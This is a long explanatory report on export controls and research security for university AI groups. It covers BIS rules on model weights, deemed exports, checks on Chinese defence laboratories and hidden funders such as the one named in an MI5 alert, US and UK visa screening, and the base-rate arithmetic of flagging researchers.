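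Open-weight models were exempt. BIS knew of none above the threshold, and judged that the benefits of letting developers publish weights outweighed the risks for the time being. A laboratory could also train published weights further, using up to $2\times10^{25}$ operations and in some cases more, without the resulting model falling under the entry. Closed models were also exempt if they were weaker than the best open model, since there would be little reason to steal them.

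By default, BIS would deny licences for most of the world and approve them for 18 allies and partners. The licence requirement did not apply to deemed exports to employees of organisations headquartered in the United States or one of those 18 places. A Chinese engineer at an American AI company could have worked with its weights without a licence, but a visitor still employed by a university in Beijing could not have relied on the exemption. BIS was trying to keep weights away from foreign institutions without shutting out the foreign engineers American laboratories depend on.

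The entry never took practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and told BIS officials not to enforce it, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). But the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported that BIS sent a final rule rescinding parts of the text to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew that final rule in March. Morrison Foerster says it was unclear in this period which parts of the original rule remained valid.

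The remote-access rule of November 2026 settled the licensing question for model weights by removing 4E091. Following an executive order, BIS now writes "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", including in this rule. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and the idea of licensing weights is still under discussion. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections regardless.

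Removing the entry also reopened the question of how to classify weights. The letter E in 4E091 marks technology, so the deemed export rule clearly applied to the weights the entry covered. Without the entry, a lawyer could argue that a file of weights is closer to object code, because a computer runs it and a person can learn little by reading it. If that is right, giving the file to a visitor in the United States would not be a deemed export. A university shouldn't rely on this argument without asking BIS, and the argument wouldn't cover the visitor taking the file home.

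### The Roth case

The best-known prosecution of an American academic for sharing technology with students is the ITAR case against J. Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee. Roth worked with a small Knoxville company, Atmospheric Glow Technologies, on its Air Force contract to develop plasma actuators, which use electrically charged air to help control a drone in flight. He gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to the project's technical data without a licence. In 2006 he also carried project documents to China on a lecture trip, although the university's export control officer had warned him that the work was restricted. A jury convicted him in 2008, he was sentenced to four years in prison, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 2011.

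Roth's university post didn't protect him because the ITAR's exclusion depends on researchers being free to share their results, and the Air Force had restricted his. The data also concerned a military aircraft, so it made no difference that the students were enrolled in a degree programme and working on an American campus. On appeal, the court held that prosecutors had to prove Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data were on the State Department's munitions list.

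The Roth case is a poor guide to the risk in ordinary AI research, because Roth was working on a weapons contract and had received a direct warning. It is much more relevant to the Pentagon drone contract with the citizenship clause, since a professor who had signed that clause could hardly claim not to have known about any restrictions.

### A doctoral student on a university cluster

Suppose a Chinese doctoral student trains language models on her American university's H100s. She writes her own code, uses public libraries and plans to publish. She doesn't need a licence. The chips are controlled, but they stay in the machine room, and she receives no technology for designing or producing them. The university needs to reassess only if her work changes, for example if she joins the team that maintains the cluster and gains access to the chip vendor's confidential manuals or source code.

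A student might log in from Hefei while home for the summer. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The November 2026 rule narrows that position for data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China. The rule does not target a student's own experiments, but jobs she runs for a Chinese company that employs her could be covered, and the university should forbid them in the terms of the account.

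Downloads need more care than computing time. If she copies unpublished, controlled source code to a laptop in Hefei, she has made an ordinary export. The deemed export rule's exemption for object code doesn't cover compiled programs she copies there either. The simplest precaution is to keep controlled files off the general cluster.

### A visitor and a company's unreleased weights

A lecturer from a Chinese university might spend a year with an American group that studies how language models fail, and an AI company might lend the group an unreleased model under a non-disclosure agreement. Even if the group intends to publish its findings, the model's weights would still be the company's secret and subject to the EAR.

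Before the lecturer opens the file, the host university should ask the company how it classifies the weights. Now that 4E091 is gone, the answer will usually be EAR99, in which case the lecturer's Chinese citizenship alone won't trigger a licence requirement, but his employer might. If his home university is on the Entity List and still employs him, the host should assume that it needs a licence to give him the weights. It should also check for orders covering that model, like those on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company may be stricter than the law and allow only named employees of the host university to access the file.

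If the project only measures the model's answers, the lecturer may not need the weights. The company can keep the model on its own servers and let him send questions. Even the AI Diffusion Rule placed no new restrictions on this kind of access. This arrangement protects the weights much better, but some capability can still transfer, because a small model can learn a good deal from a stronger one's written answers, as Qwen did from R1's. A company that worries about copying should set a limit in the agreement on how many answers a visitor can collect, because export law probably won't impose one.

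### A chip-design group with confidential process data

Suppose a chip manufacturer gives a university group confidential data on its production process so that the group can train a model to lay out circuits. If one of the group's doctoral students is Chinese, giving that student access to the data may require a licence.

The university should get the classification from the manufacturer in writing before anyone uploads the data. Data on an old process might not need a licence for China, but data for producing an advanced AI processor could fall under 3E001 and need one, unless an exclusion applies to that exact entry. The manufacturer knows its process best, but the university releases the data, so it can't pass all the responsibility back to the manufacturer.

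If a licence is necessary, the group can let the student work with a published design kit while other members handle the confidential one. She can write the layout algorithm, test it on public circuits and co-author the paper. But colleagues who help her debug the model may describe the controlled process without noticing. A trained model might also reproduce parts of its training data, so the group should check what its outputs reveal before giving her access to them.

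The law doesn't require barring every foreign student from the project, though that would be simpler. A Chinese student with a green card needs no licence, and a German student might not need one for the same files. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) regulate what people see, and hiring is covered by other laws.

### Applying for the licence

For certain work visas, employers must certify on the petition, Form I-129, whether the researcher will need a licence to see controlled technology, as New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* explains. These employers have to settle the question before the researcher arrives. Students and many visiting scholars come on other visas, so the university needs its own reminder to check whether they need a licence.

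Each application covers one person. BIS's guidelines ask for a passport, a visa, work papers where relevant, and a résumé that explains every gap, including any military service. A letter must set out what the person will see, where and in what form, and a phrase like "for research purposes" is too vague. The university also submits a plan for keeping other foreign persons away from the technology, which BIS expects to cover computer security, physical security and staff training. For the layout project, a useful letter would name the process, list the files and describe the student's task, so that her supervisor knows which conversations the licence allows.

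BIS's stated policy is to approve an application if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the applicant accepts the licence conditions. It also applies whatever licensing policy governs the technology, so meeting these two criteria doesn't guarantee approval for advanced chips. BIS gives real weight to the researcher's résumé when assessing risk, so two students of the same nationality may get different decisions if one has spent five years in a military laboratory.

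After approval, the student has to certify in writing that she understands the terms, and the university normally reports once a year on her immigration and employment status. The approval lasts only while her visa and any required work authorisation remain valid. BIS warns that applicants often report "no change" when a visa has expired, which can put them in breach of the licence. If she gets a green card, the university sends BIS a copy and the yearly reports stop. If she leaves, the university reports her departure and, if it knows, where she has gone.

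## Checking a partner institution and who pays for its research

To comply with export law, a university often has to find out which institution employs a visitor or is behind a proposal. It then has to learn whether that institution works for its country's armed forces or intelligence services, which the institution's English name may not reveal. Official lists help, but they mostly cover whole universities and companies, while the military or intelligence tie may belong to one laboratory or one funder.

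### Ties between Chinese universities and the state's security bodies

The best-known defence-linked universities are the "Seven Sons of National Defence": Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Northwestern Polytechnical University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs all seven. The arms industry has long relied on their graduates and research, though they also do plenty of civilian research. BIS had put all seven on the Entity List by the end of 2020.

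The defence-industry agency, SASTIND, helps run at least 58 civilian universities, according to *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?* (Stoff, Sava and Eads, 2026), a study from a US non-profit that favours tighter restrictions. These universities prioritise combining civilian and defence research, but a foreign partner can learn little from that about a particular department.

Many civilian campuses also host defence laboratories. SASTIND and the military's equipment department set up some of them directly. Others, called defence core discipline laboratories, are mostly at the Seven Sons. Although the Ministry of Education is a civilian ministry, its "Type B" key laboratories mainly do defence research. SASTIND also supervises some state key laboratories whose names don't mention defence. Peking, Tongji and Wuhan universities each have at least one defence laboratory.

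Military researchers sometimes give their employer a civilian-sounding name when they publish. Alex Joske of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, found in *Picking Flowers, Making Honey* (2018) that scientists from the Chinese military's Information Engineering University sometimes called it the "Zhengzhou Information Science and Technology Institute" and sometimes used its real name. MERICS (2023), a German institute that studies China, lists a paper that researchers from the same university wrote with researchers at a Finnish university of applied sciences on using deep learning to identify encrypted internet traffic.

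Some universities also have ties to the intelligence services, which a check for military ties alone would miss. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, describes a 2014 hacking contest that a Southeast University professor ran with a contractor for the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence service. Contestants earned points for hacking real targets in the United States.

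### The check, from the name to the sponsor

Suppose an American computer vision group receives a proposal from the National Key Laboratory of Science & Technology on Multispectral Information Processing. The laboratory belongs to the School of Artificial Intelligence and Automation at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan.

The group should first ask for the laboratory's Chinese name and any others it has used. Stoff and colleagues found a Chinese name for this laboratory that includes *guofang*, "national defence", which the English name leaves out. Only two of the 45 defence laboratories in their study had the word "defense" in any English name. Chinese pages can also obscure the term, as a Peking University list did by shortening *guofang* to "GF".

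Archived web pages are worth checking because laboratories rewrite their descriptions. In 2019 the State Key Laboratory of Powder Metallurgy at Central South University said it supplied materials for "strategic weapons". Its current page mentions "key strategies" instead.

The next step is to find out who runs the laboratory. Universities run some laboratories jointly with arms companies. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence electronics company, helps run a vacuum electronics laboratory at a university in Chengdu. China's main missile manufacturer helps run a welding laboratory at Harbin Institute of Technology.

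The group then has to find out which laboratory its contacts work in. A professor elsewhere in the Wuhan school may have nothing to do with the defence laboratory, and a check on the university as a whole wouldn't show this. The quickest way to find out is usually to look at the contacts' papers from the past five years or so. The group should note every affiliation that they and their regular co-authors list, since a researcher may name a civilian department on one paper and a defence laboratory on another.

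Funding acknowledgements can reveal a purpose that the paper does not mention. A University of Florida professor and three researchers from Xidian University's radar signal processing laboratory, a defence laboratory, wrote a paper on detecting targets by radar. Its funding included a $270,000 US National Science Foundation grant for car radar and a Chinese grant whose description, according to Stoff and colleagues, refers to radar in "deception jamming scenarios". Such jamming can protect an aircraft from guided missiles. A prospective partner can ask for current grant numbers and look them up before joint work begins.

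Finally, the group should check where the funding originated, because the funder named on a paper may be passing on someone else's money. It should ask in writing who ultimately pays, through which bodies, and what the payer receives in return. A partner who can't answer may not know, but the group should still wait until someone can answer.

### The MI5 alert on a hidden sponsor

On 30 September 2026 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned universities about the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI), also known in English as the China Academy of General Technology. It was the first such alert MI5 had published independently, according to AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026).

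MI5 had identified more than 100 UK-linked academics who had contributed to projects funded by the institute, on subjects including AI, cybersecurity, covert communications and steganography (hiding a message inside a file or object). Jones (2026), in *MI5 tells universities to review ties to China-linked research funder*, quotes the alert's central allegation that the institute's "primary purpose" is to fund research that directly improves the MSS's technical capability for espionage.

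MI5 accepted that many of the academics had acted in good faith. Some may not have known that CGTRI was involved, because it was funding a Chinese research project they were contributing to. Some British-based academics received Chinese honours as well as research money, according to a Guardian report reposted in China Money Network's *MI5 Issues Spy Alert to UK Universities Over Chinese Front Company* (2026). According to the same report, MI5 believes it has clear evidence that sensitive information reached Chinese intelligence.

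China's embassy in London called the allegations "imaginary and purely fabricated" and accused Britain of undermining research cooperation. The press reports include MI5's conclusions but not the intelligence behind them, so an outsider can't tell who is right. A British university still has to act on the alert, because it changes the university's legal position.

Under section 3 of the National Security Act 2023, people can commit an offence without intending to help a foreign intelligence service if they ought reasonably to have known that their conduct could materially help one. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison. Before the alert, academics could plausibly say they had no way of knowing what CGTRI was. Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026), an article on a British higher education site, points out that anyone doing research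 with the institute's support can now be expected to know about its links to the MSS. Section 17 of the Act covers obtaining a material benefit from a foreign intelligence service, so accepting a grant or a paid award could also be an offence.

MI5 told anyone who continues such research to take legal advice on both offences. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, wrote to every vice-chancellor asking them to help staff end all arrangements with the institute. Academics whose work finished before the alert are in a better position, because the test is what they should have known when they acted. The hardest case is someone still working on a CGTRI project without knowing it. MI5 advised academics to find out who ultimately funds any collaboration with a Chinese institution, and a court would probably ask whether they had tried.

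Ordinary checks missed the institute mainly because they cover the partner rather than its funder. An academic who joined a Chinese university's project would have looked up the university, and may have had no contract with CGTRI. Wonkhe notes that Britain also has no national database of international research collaborations, and even with one, an overseas partner's ultimate funder would be very hard to trace. Each university could see only its own few projects, so it was unlikely to notice that 100 academics shared a sponsor.

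Some of the information was public, though. Nine days after the alert, *Sheffield professor collaborated on work funded by a front for Chinese intelligence* (Simpson, 2026) reported three papers funded by the institute and involving a Sheffield professor. If the papers acknowledged the funding, as papers normally do, a careful reader could have found the institute's name but would still have had to find out what the institute was.

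Specialists can sometimes work that out from open sources. A year earlier, *BIETA* (Thorne, 2025), an analysis from the security company Recorded Future, concluded that another Beijing institute that worked on steganography was almost certainly affiliated with the MSS. Few university offices could research every funder in this depth. MI5 recommends that British universities use the government's Research Collaboration Advice Team, according to *MI5 Warns Over 100 Academics Helped China's Espionage Plans* (Muncaster, 2026).

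### What the lists cover and where they disagree

| Tool | Whom it names | Effect | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS Entity List | Foreign organisations, including universities, that BIS considers a risk to national security or foreign policy | A licence is necessary to send them items under the EAR | Many defence laboratories at unlisted universities; hidden funders |
| Pentagon's section 1286 list | Foreign institutions that the Pentagon links to problematic activity, and certain talent programmes | Affects Pentagon research funding | Most defence laboratories by name |
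| Pentagon's section 1260H list | Chinese military companies that operate in the United States | Limits Pentagon contracts and research awards | Most universities |
| ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker | Chinese universities, plus military, security and arms-industry bodies | None in law; gives a risk rating | Some laboratories; hidden funders |

The lists serve different purposes, and a university can easily misread them. The Entity List restricts what an American may send to Beihang. It does not forbid writing a paper with someone there if everything they exchange is published or qualifies as fundamental research. The 1260H list can help a university check a company that sponsors a Chinese laboratory, but it contains almost nothing about the laboratory's university. ASPI's tracker, which dates from 2019, covers far more universities than the legal lists, and its ratings are analysts'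 judgements.

Datenna (2026), a company that sells data on Chinese firms, reports that Beihang and the University of Science and Technology of China are on both BIS's and the Pentagon's lists, while Shanghai Jiao Tong University is on neither. Yet Shanghai Jiao Tong and Peking University jointly run a defence laboratory for making microscopic devices. Stoff and colleagues found the laboratory's Chinese title in a 1997 Shanghai yearbook.

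Kharon, another data company, reports that a different Shanghai Jiao Tong laboratory solved a problem for a hypersonic missile project. The laboratory's head said the work contributed to a successful test in 2014. The laboratory did not disclose this work while collaborating with the engineering institute that its university ran with the University of Michigan. These companies sell screening services and so benefit from alarming findings, but this finding rests on an interview that the laboratory's head gave to a Chinese state-run journal.

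The Pentagon's section 1286 list names only six Chinese defence laboratories. Some of the others belong to universities on the list, so searching for the parent university may still find them. ASPI's tracker and a 2022 directory from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute cover many more, though not all. China is also reorganising its national laboratories into a single system, which will probably make civilian and defence laboratories harder to tell apart by name.

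The Entity List also leaves a gap for companies owned by listed organisations. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the list to affiliates at least half owned by listed organisations, but in November it suspended the rule for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. A university that works with a start-up majority-owned by Beihang should record the ownership now, since the start-up could need a licence within weeks. The rule would change little for laboratories on campus, which are usually part of the university itself.

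### Counts of joint papers

Stoff and colleagues began with more than 200 Chinese laboratories that they knew or suspected did defence work, and gathered over 300 versions of their names. They searched a publications database for papers from January 2019 to July 2025, dropped any with more than 15 authors, and then looked for evidence of each laboratory's official status. This left 1,793 papers written jointly by American institutions and 45 defence laboratories, and 313 of these papers acknowledged US federal funding.

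The same 45 laboratories published 52,703 papers over the period, so only about 3% had an American co-author. Most of the heaviest collaborators work on metals, welding and other materials, so the total is weak evidence about AI collaboration. The powder metallurgy laboratory at Central South University accounts for 285 of the papers. Stoff and colleagues found only one Chinese source that calls it a national defence laboratory, and included it largely because of its history, staff and air force visitors.

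In 2025 the consultancy Strategy Risks studied AI research specifically. It counted the papers that two state-backed laboratories, Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI), had written with overseas researchers, and noted the Western funders acknowledged in them. *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025), a press release from the study's sponsor, the Human Rights Foundation, puts the number of these papers at roughly 3,000 since 2020. NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* puts the laboratories' total output at 11,000 papers up to August 2025, so more than a quarter would be joint work with overseas researchers.

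SAIRI's director came from CETC, which built a policing system used for mass detention in Xinjiang. SAIRI's papers acknowledged the US National Science Foundation 13 times, the National Institutes of Health three times and the Office of Naval Research once. In Britain, a University of Bath project that worked on recognising people by the way they walk received $13 million of public money and formally listed Zhejiang Lab as a partner. Strategy Risks argues that funders' checks miss such laboratories because the laboratories rarely receive grants directly and usually appear only as co-authors.

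Strider (2025), a company that sells research-security services, counted over 8,000 papers since 2020 on which researchers across Britain collaborated with Chinese organisations linked to the military. That category is far broader than the defence laboratories in the American count, so the two totals aren't comparable.

### Partners outside China

The evidence on other countries is much thinner, but the same questions apply. Iran's defence ministry runs Malek Ashtar University of Technology, which the UN Security Council sanctioned in 2010 over nuclear and missile work. Civilian Iranian universities may also have state sponsors. In 2023 the Jewish Chronicle reported that researchers at at least 11 British universities had worked with Iranian colleagues on studies with possible military uses, including an Iranian government-funded study on drone engines.

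The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) helped found the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology (Skoltech) in Russia in 2011. MIT ended the partnership in February 2022, the day after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. That August, the US State Department sanctioned Skoltech, citing its work for makers of tanks and military aircraft. A partner that looked acceptable at signing can become a legal problem later, so a long agreement needs repeat checks and a right to end it early.

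The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reported in 2018 that at least 100 papers by North Korean and foreign co-authors had identifiable military or dual-use significance. A 2016 UN resolution requires countries to suspend most scientific cooperation with people sponsored by the North Korean state, so a university should refuse North Korean partnerships by default.

In the Gulf, the concern is often who else the partner institution works with. The Financial Times reported in October 2023 that some staff at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia feared losing access to American AI chips because of the university's work with Chinese institutions. One of the joint projects was AceGPT, an Arabic language model. An American group with a Gulf partner should ask who else can use the computing cluster and the shared files.

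### How much an affiliation reveals

Many scientists object that a partner's affiliation is a poor guide to what a project transfers. They argue that the results will be published anyway, the work is often years from any application, and the American side learns from it too. Most research in science and engineering has a possible military use, so a rule based on affiliation could stop a lot of harmless work.

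Stoff and colleagues reply that papers leave out raw data, details of technique and much of the know-how, and that China would hardly send so many students abroad if reading papers were enough. They also argue that a defence laboratory has to look for military uses in whatever it studies, so the American partner's peaceful intentions don't reduce the risk. The first point fits the case of DeepSeek's R1, which other groups struggled to reproduce even with the paper. But that point applies to people who worked closely together, and Stoff and colleagues acknowledge that joint papers give little insight into how the authors worked. Many of the ties they counted were probably informal.

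Two of the papers behind these counts show why the details matter. In its press release, the Human Rights Foundation describes AlphaTracker, a program with contributors from MIT and Johns Hopkins, as able to continuously monitor individuals in a crowd. Its developers built it to track laboratory mice and released the code, so a Chinese police contractor could download it without knowing any of them. The car radar paper is more worrying, because the Chinese grant's description covers jamming. But this evidence isn't enough to support the conclusion by Stoff and colleagues that the American research is being used to improve Chinese military radar. The grant shows what the Xidian researchers wanted to do, but not what the Florida professor contributed.

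An affiliation is therefore best used to decide how closely to examine a project. If the partner works in a defence laboratory and the project suits that laboratory's purpose, the university should normally refuse, even when the paper would be public. An example would be working with a Beihang group on target recognition for drones. A proof in pure mathematics with a Beihang professor who has no defence funding is a much smaller risk. The university can reasonably allow it if the collaborators exchange only drafts and the professor gets no account on the university's cluster.

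## Screening visiting researchers and students

A university that has checked a partner's laboratory and funders still has to screen the person who wants to visit. Governments do part of this screening when they issue visas, but they only decide who may enter the country. The host university decides what visitors can access once they arrive, and it is usually the only one to screen collaborators who never travel.

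### Who comes and what they can open

*Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026) estimates that about 62,800 Chinese students were studying mathematics or computer science in the United States in 2024–25. Many of them never join a research group. The terms vary for those who do, and the table shows the access that is common in university AI groups.

| Who | Terms | Code and data | Computing power |
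|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student | Enrolled for several years, often paid by the laboratory | Most of the group's files | A regular share of the cluster |
| State-funded scholar | A student or visitor whose own government pays | The same as others in that role | The same as others in that role |
| Postdoc | Usually a university employee for a few years | Most files, including unpublished projects | A regular share, sometimes with administrator rights |
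| Short-term visitor | A guest for weeks or months, usually still employed at home | One project's files | A guest account |
| Remote collaborator | No visa, and often no contract with the host | Whatever the partners share | Sometimes a remote account |

If a group keeps all its code in one repository, a visiting researcher who stays three weeks can copy as much of it as a doctoral student can.

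The China Scholarship Council (CSC), a Chinese government body, pays for many of the state-funded scholars. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported in 2020 that the council was supporting at least 26,000 people a year in the United States, mostly doctoral students and postdocs. Some of its scholarships are for technologies prioritized in China's national strategies, and recipients may have to return to China for at least two years afterwards. This condition makes it more likely that their tacit knowledge ends up in China, but that is an open purpose of the scholarship, not a sign of spying. A host should ask to see the scholar's contract and check it for any duty to report on the research or to repay the money if the scholar stays abroad.

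### American visa rules

The main American bar is *Proclamation 10043* (Trump, 2020), which suspended the entry of certain Chinese citizens who want to study or do research on an F (student) or J (exchange visitor) visa. It applies to people who receive funding from a Chinese organisation that "implements or supports" the country's military-civil fusion strategy, or who have ever worked, studied or done research at one. The proclamation defines that strategy as acquiring foreign technology and diverting it to military use. It exempts undergraduates, green card holders, spouses of US citizens or green card holders, and people in fields that would not help the strategy.

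The proclamation doesn't list any organisations and gives the Secretary of State sole discretion to identify who is covered. The State Department has named AI as a covered field, but has not published its list of organisations or of exempt fields. Applicants can only guess whether they are covered from other sources, such as the Entity List, and a degree from one of the Seven Sons is an obvious warning sign.

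Suppose a Chinese woman earned her bachelor's degree at Beihang, spent five years at a software company in Singapore, and wants to start a doctorate on language models in Ohio. If the State Department counts Beihang among the covered institutions, the proclamation bars her, regardless of what she studied there or plans to do next. A man who informally advises a defence laboratory, but whose résumé lists only a civilian university, might get his visa. The proclamation also doesn't cover the H-1B work visa, which some postdocs use.

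The State Department had revoked about 1,000 visas under the proclamation by autumn 2020, and it refused 1,964 in fiscal year 2021. CSET estimated that the proclamation could block 9 to 15% of Chinese graduate students seeking visas. The Biden administration kept enforcing the proclamation, which has no end date.

Policy has fluctuated since then. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would aggressively revoke Chinese students' visas, including those of students with Communist Party ties or in "critical fields", a term the announcement did not define. That August, Trump talked of admitting 600,000 Chinese students. A Chinese student studying AI could not tell from these statements whether it was safe to fly home for the summer, because a student whose visa is revoked while abroad needs a new one to return.

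In July 2026 the administration issued a rule limiting foreign students to four years per entry, after which they would have to apply for an extension. The existing rules let them stay for as long as their course lasted. The administration said the change would reduce visa fraud and strengthen national security, according to *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students* (Quaggin, 2026). Judge Dennis Saylor suspended the rule before it took effect and struck it down on 16 November, according to the Chinese news article *特朗普拟限缩国际学生与记者签证期限 联邦法官裁定驳回* (中国侨网, 2026). He objected that it would rule out study as long as a doctorate. The administration had already appealed against the suspension. The limit would have been a poor way to find military ties because it applied to students of every nationality, but it would have let officials review most doctoral students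 again midway through their degrees.

### Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme

Britain screens some foreign researchers and students before they apply for a visa. Under the Foreign Office's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), postgraduates and researchers from most countries need a certificate to work on listed subjects that could contribute to advanced weapons. These subjects can include some AI research. Citizens of the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and Japan are exempt.

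The UK government's *UK strategic export controls 2025* gives the decisions for that year, from which the refusal rates below follow.

| 2025 | Approved | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 23,999 | 997 | 4.0% |
| Researchers | 4,371 | 346 | 7.3% |
| Total | 28,370 | 1,343 | 4.5% |

ATAS applications doubled from about 17,000 in 2017 to about 35,000 in 2025, according to a minister in a January debate transcribed by Parallel Parliament (2026), a site that republishes British parliamentary records. The minister attributed the rise partly to the scheme's expansion. About 98% of applicants get an answer within 30 working days, but that can still be too late. The University of St Andrews makes no formal offer until the certificate arrives, and the student can't apply for a visa without the offer. About a tenth of its ATAS students had their start dates affected. The MP who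 called the debate had also heard of companies leaving university projects because they could not wait.

Nobody outside government can judge how accurate the refusals are. The Foreign Office does not publish decisions by nationality because, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, the scheme is "country-agnostic". That term describes the scheme's decisions better than its exemptions, which are based on nationality.

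In the best-known figure on departures, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said that over 50 students linked to the Chinese military had left after Britain reformed ATAS (MI5, 2022). He did not say what they studied, whether they had been told to go, or whether any of them had taken anything. He also said the presence of almost 150,000 Chinese students in Britain was good for both sides in almost all cases.

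British screening may clear a visitor whom American rules would bar. The Henry Jackson Society, a London think tank, found hundreds of scientists at British universities whose ties to military-linked Chinese universities would keep them out of almost all postgraduate study in the United States. They were working on subjects that ATAS treats as particularly sensitive. The think tank matched names to university ratings and did not accuse the scientists of wrongdoing.

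A minister said there were no current plans to reform ATAS in response to MI5's alert about the China General Technology Research Institute, according to UK Parliament's *China General Technology Research Institute* (2026). That seems reasonable, since a check on incoming students would rarely reveal a hidden sponsor. The minister added that universities remain responsible for checking their own collaborations.

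### Cases involving students and visitors

Public cases that involve both AI and a student or visitor are rare. In the clearest one, the US Justice Department charged a Chinese graduate student with visa fraud in July 2020. He was studying machine learning at Indiana University. Prosecutors alleged that he had answered "no" to a question about military service although he had been at the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology and at an air force academy. They did not charge him with passing on any technology, and they dropped the case a year later.

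In another case that summer, prosecutors charged a visiting researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, with destroying a hard drive during an investigation into whether he had sent sensitive software to the same military university. A destroyed drive is suspicious, but prosecutors dropped this case too, and no court found that he had transferred anything.

In 2022 a jury convicted Ji Chaoqun, who had come to Chicago to study electrical engineering, of acting as an agent of China's Ministry of State Security. His task was to collect background information on engineers and scientists whom the ministry might recruit. The task did not involve AI, and a check for access to sensitive files would not have caught him.

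These cases are too few to estimate how common the problem is. Intelligence services may know of others they can't publish, and lawful transfer leaves no court record.

### Why most flags would be mistakes

Even a good screen makes many mistakes when the thing it looks for is rare. The numbers here are invented. Suppose 20,000 researchers apply and 1% of them, or 200, are a real concern. The screen catches 80% of those 200 and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It then flags 160 people correctly and 990 by mistake, and it misses 40. The chance that a flagged applicant is a real concern is

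$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.80}{0.01 \times 0.80 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.14$$

or about one in seven.

If the government refuses everyone the screen flags, it turns away about six harmless researchers for each one it was right to stop. Someone could defend this policy by arguing that a single serious leak does more harm than losing six good researchers. They would have to make that argument openly, and it would be much harder to make for a visitor who wants to work on a public dataset than for one who wants to work on drone guidance.

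Closer review makes better use of the same flags. Suppose officials read all 1,150 files and interview the applicants, and this second check catches 90% of the real concerns but wrongly flags 10% of the other applicants. They would refuse 144 people correctly and 99 by mistake. This only works if the second check uses new evidence, such as the applicant's papers or project plan, because an official who looks up the same university on the same list will repeat the first mistake.

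The screen also works much better on a narrower group. Among 1,000 applicants from defence laboratories, perhaps 20% would be a real concern. The original screen would flag 160 correctly and only 40 by mistake. This is the best argument for asking which laboratory someone worked in, not just which country or university they came from.

Nobody knows the true rates, and "real concern" is hard to define. A refusal rate, such as the 4.5% for ATAS, can't establish the true rates because it doesn't show which refusals were right.

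### Screening by nationality or university

Critics call these rules discriminatory as well as imprecise. *Proclamation 10043* applies only to Chinese citizens, and officials need no evidence that an applicant has done anything wrong. Many people chose their university at 18, for reasons unrelated to its defence work. An applicant who can't see the list can't easily show that the department has made a mistake. Simon's objection that broad exclusion reduces US research capacity is especially strong for computer science. He estimates that Chinese students make up about 30% of graduate enrolment in computer science and engineering combined.

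The security case for screening starts from the fact that a visa officer can check where applicants have worked but not what they intend. Trump argued that the Chinese authorities use some students, mostly postgraduates and postdocs, to collect intellectual property, and that those with military ties are most exposed to pressure. MI5 says that Chinese law forces individuals to cooperate with the Party, so a visitor's good intentions may not be enough. The minister told Parliament in the ATAS debate that sensitive knowledge can't be recovered once it has been shared, which favours checking people before they arrive.

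The argument about pressure is serious, but it applies to nearly every Chinese citizen with family at home, so it doesn't help a university decide whom to refuse. Recent work in a defence laboratory is a better guide, as it is when assessing partners. An old degree from a defence-linked university justifies more questions, but on its own it is weak grounds for refusal.

### The host's own procedure

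A host knows the project and the systems far better than a visa officer. It should ask every foreign visitor the same questions, since questioning only Chinese visitors risks a discrimination complaint and leaves everyone else unscreened. It should ask these questions before sending an invitation, because withdrawing one is awkward and expensive.

Screening questions are more useful when they are specific. The Indiana case depended on whether someone had "served" in the military, and a student at a military university might honestly be unsure whether they had. A host can instead ask whether the visitor has ever studied or worked at an institution run by the armed forces or security services. It should also ask who will employ and pay the visitor during the stay, what the visitor owes in return, and whether the visitor will keep working for their home laboratory. The host can check the answers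 against the visitor's recent papers. It must separately decide whether sharing any files with the visitor requires a deemed-export licence.

The next step is to decide what needs protecting. MI5 advises organisations to identify their "crown jewels", which in a university AI group are usually few: a sponsor's confidential data, unreleased weights, passwords for a company's models, and perhaps results that are close to publication. The visitor should get a personal account without administrator rights, access to one project's files, a limit on computing time and an end date. Protected files should be stored where that account can't access them. The weights of a model with 7 billion parameters take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, and a fast campus connection can copy them in about two minutes, so a download alert would probably come too late.

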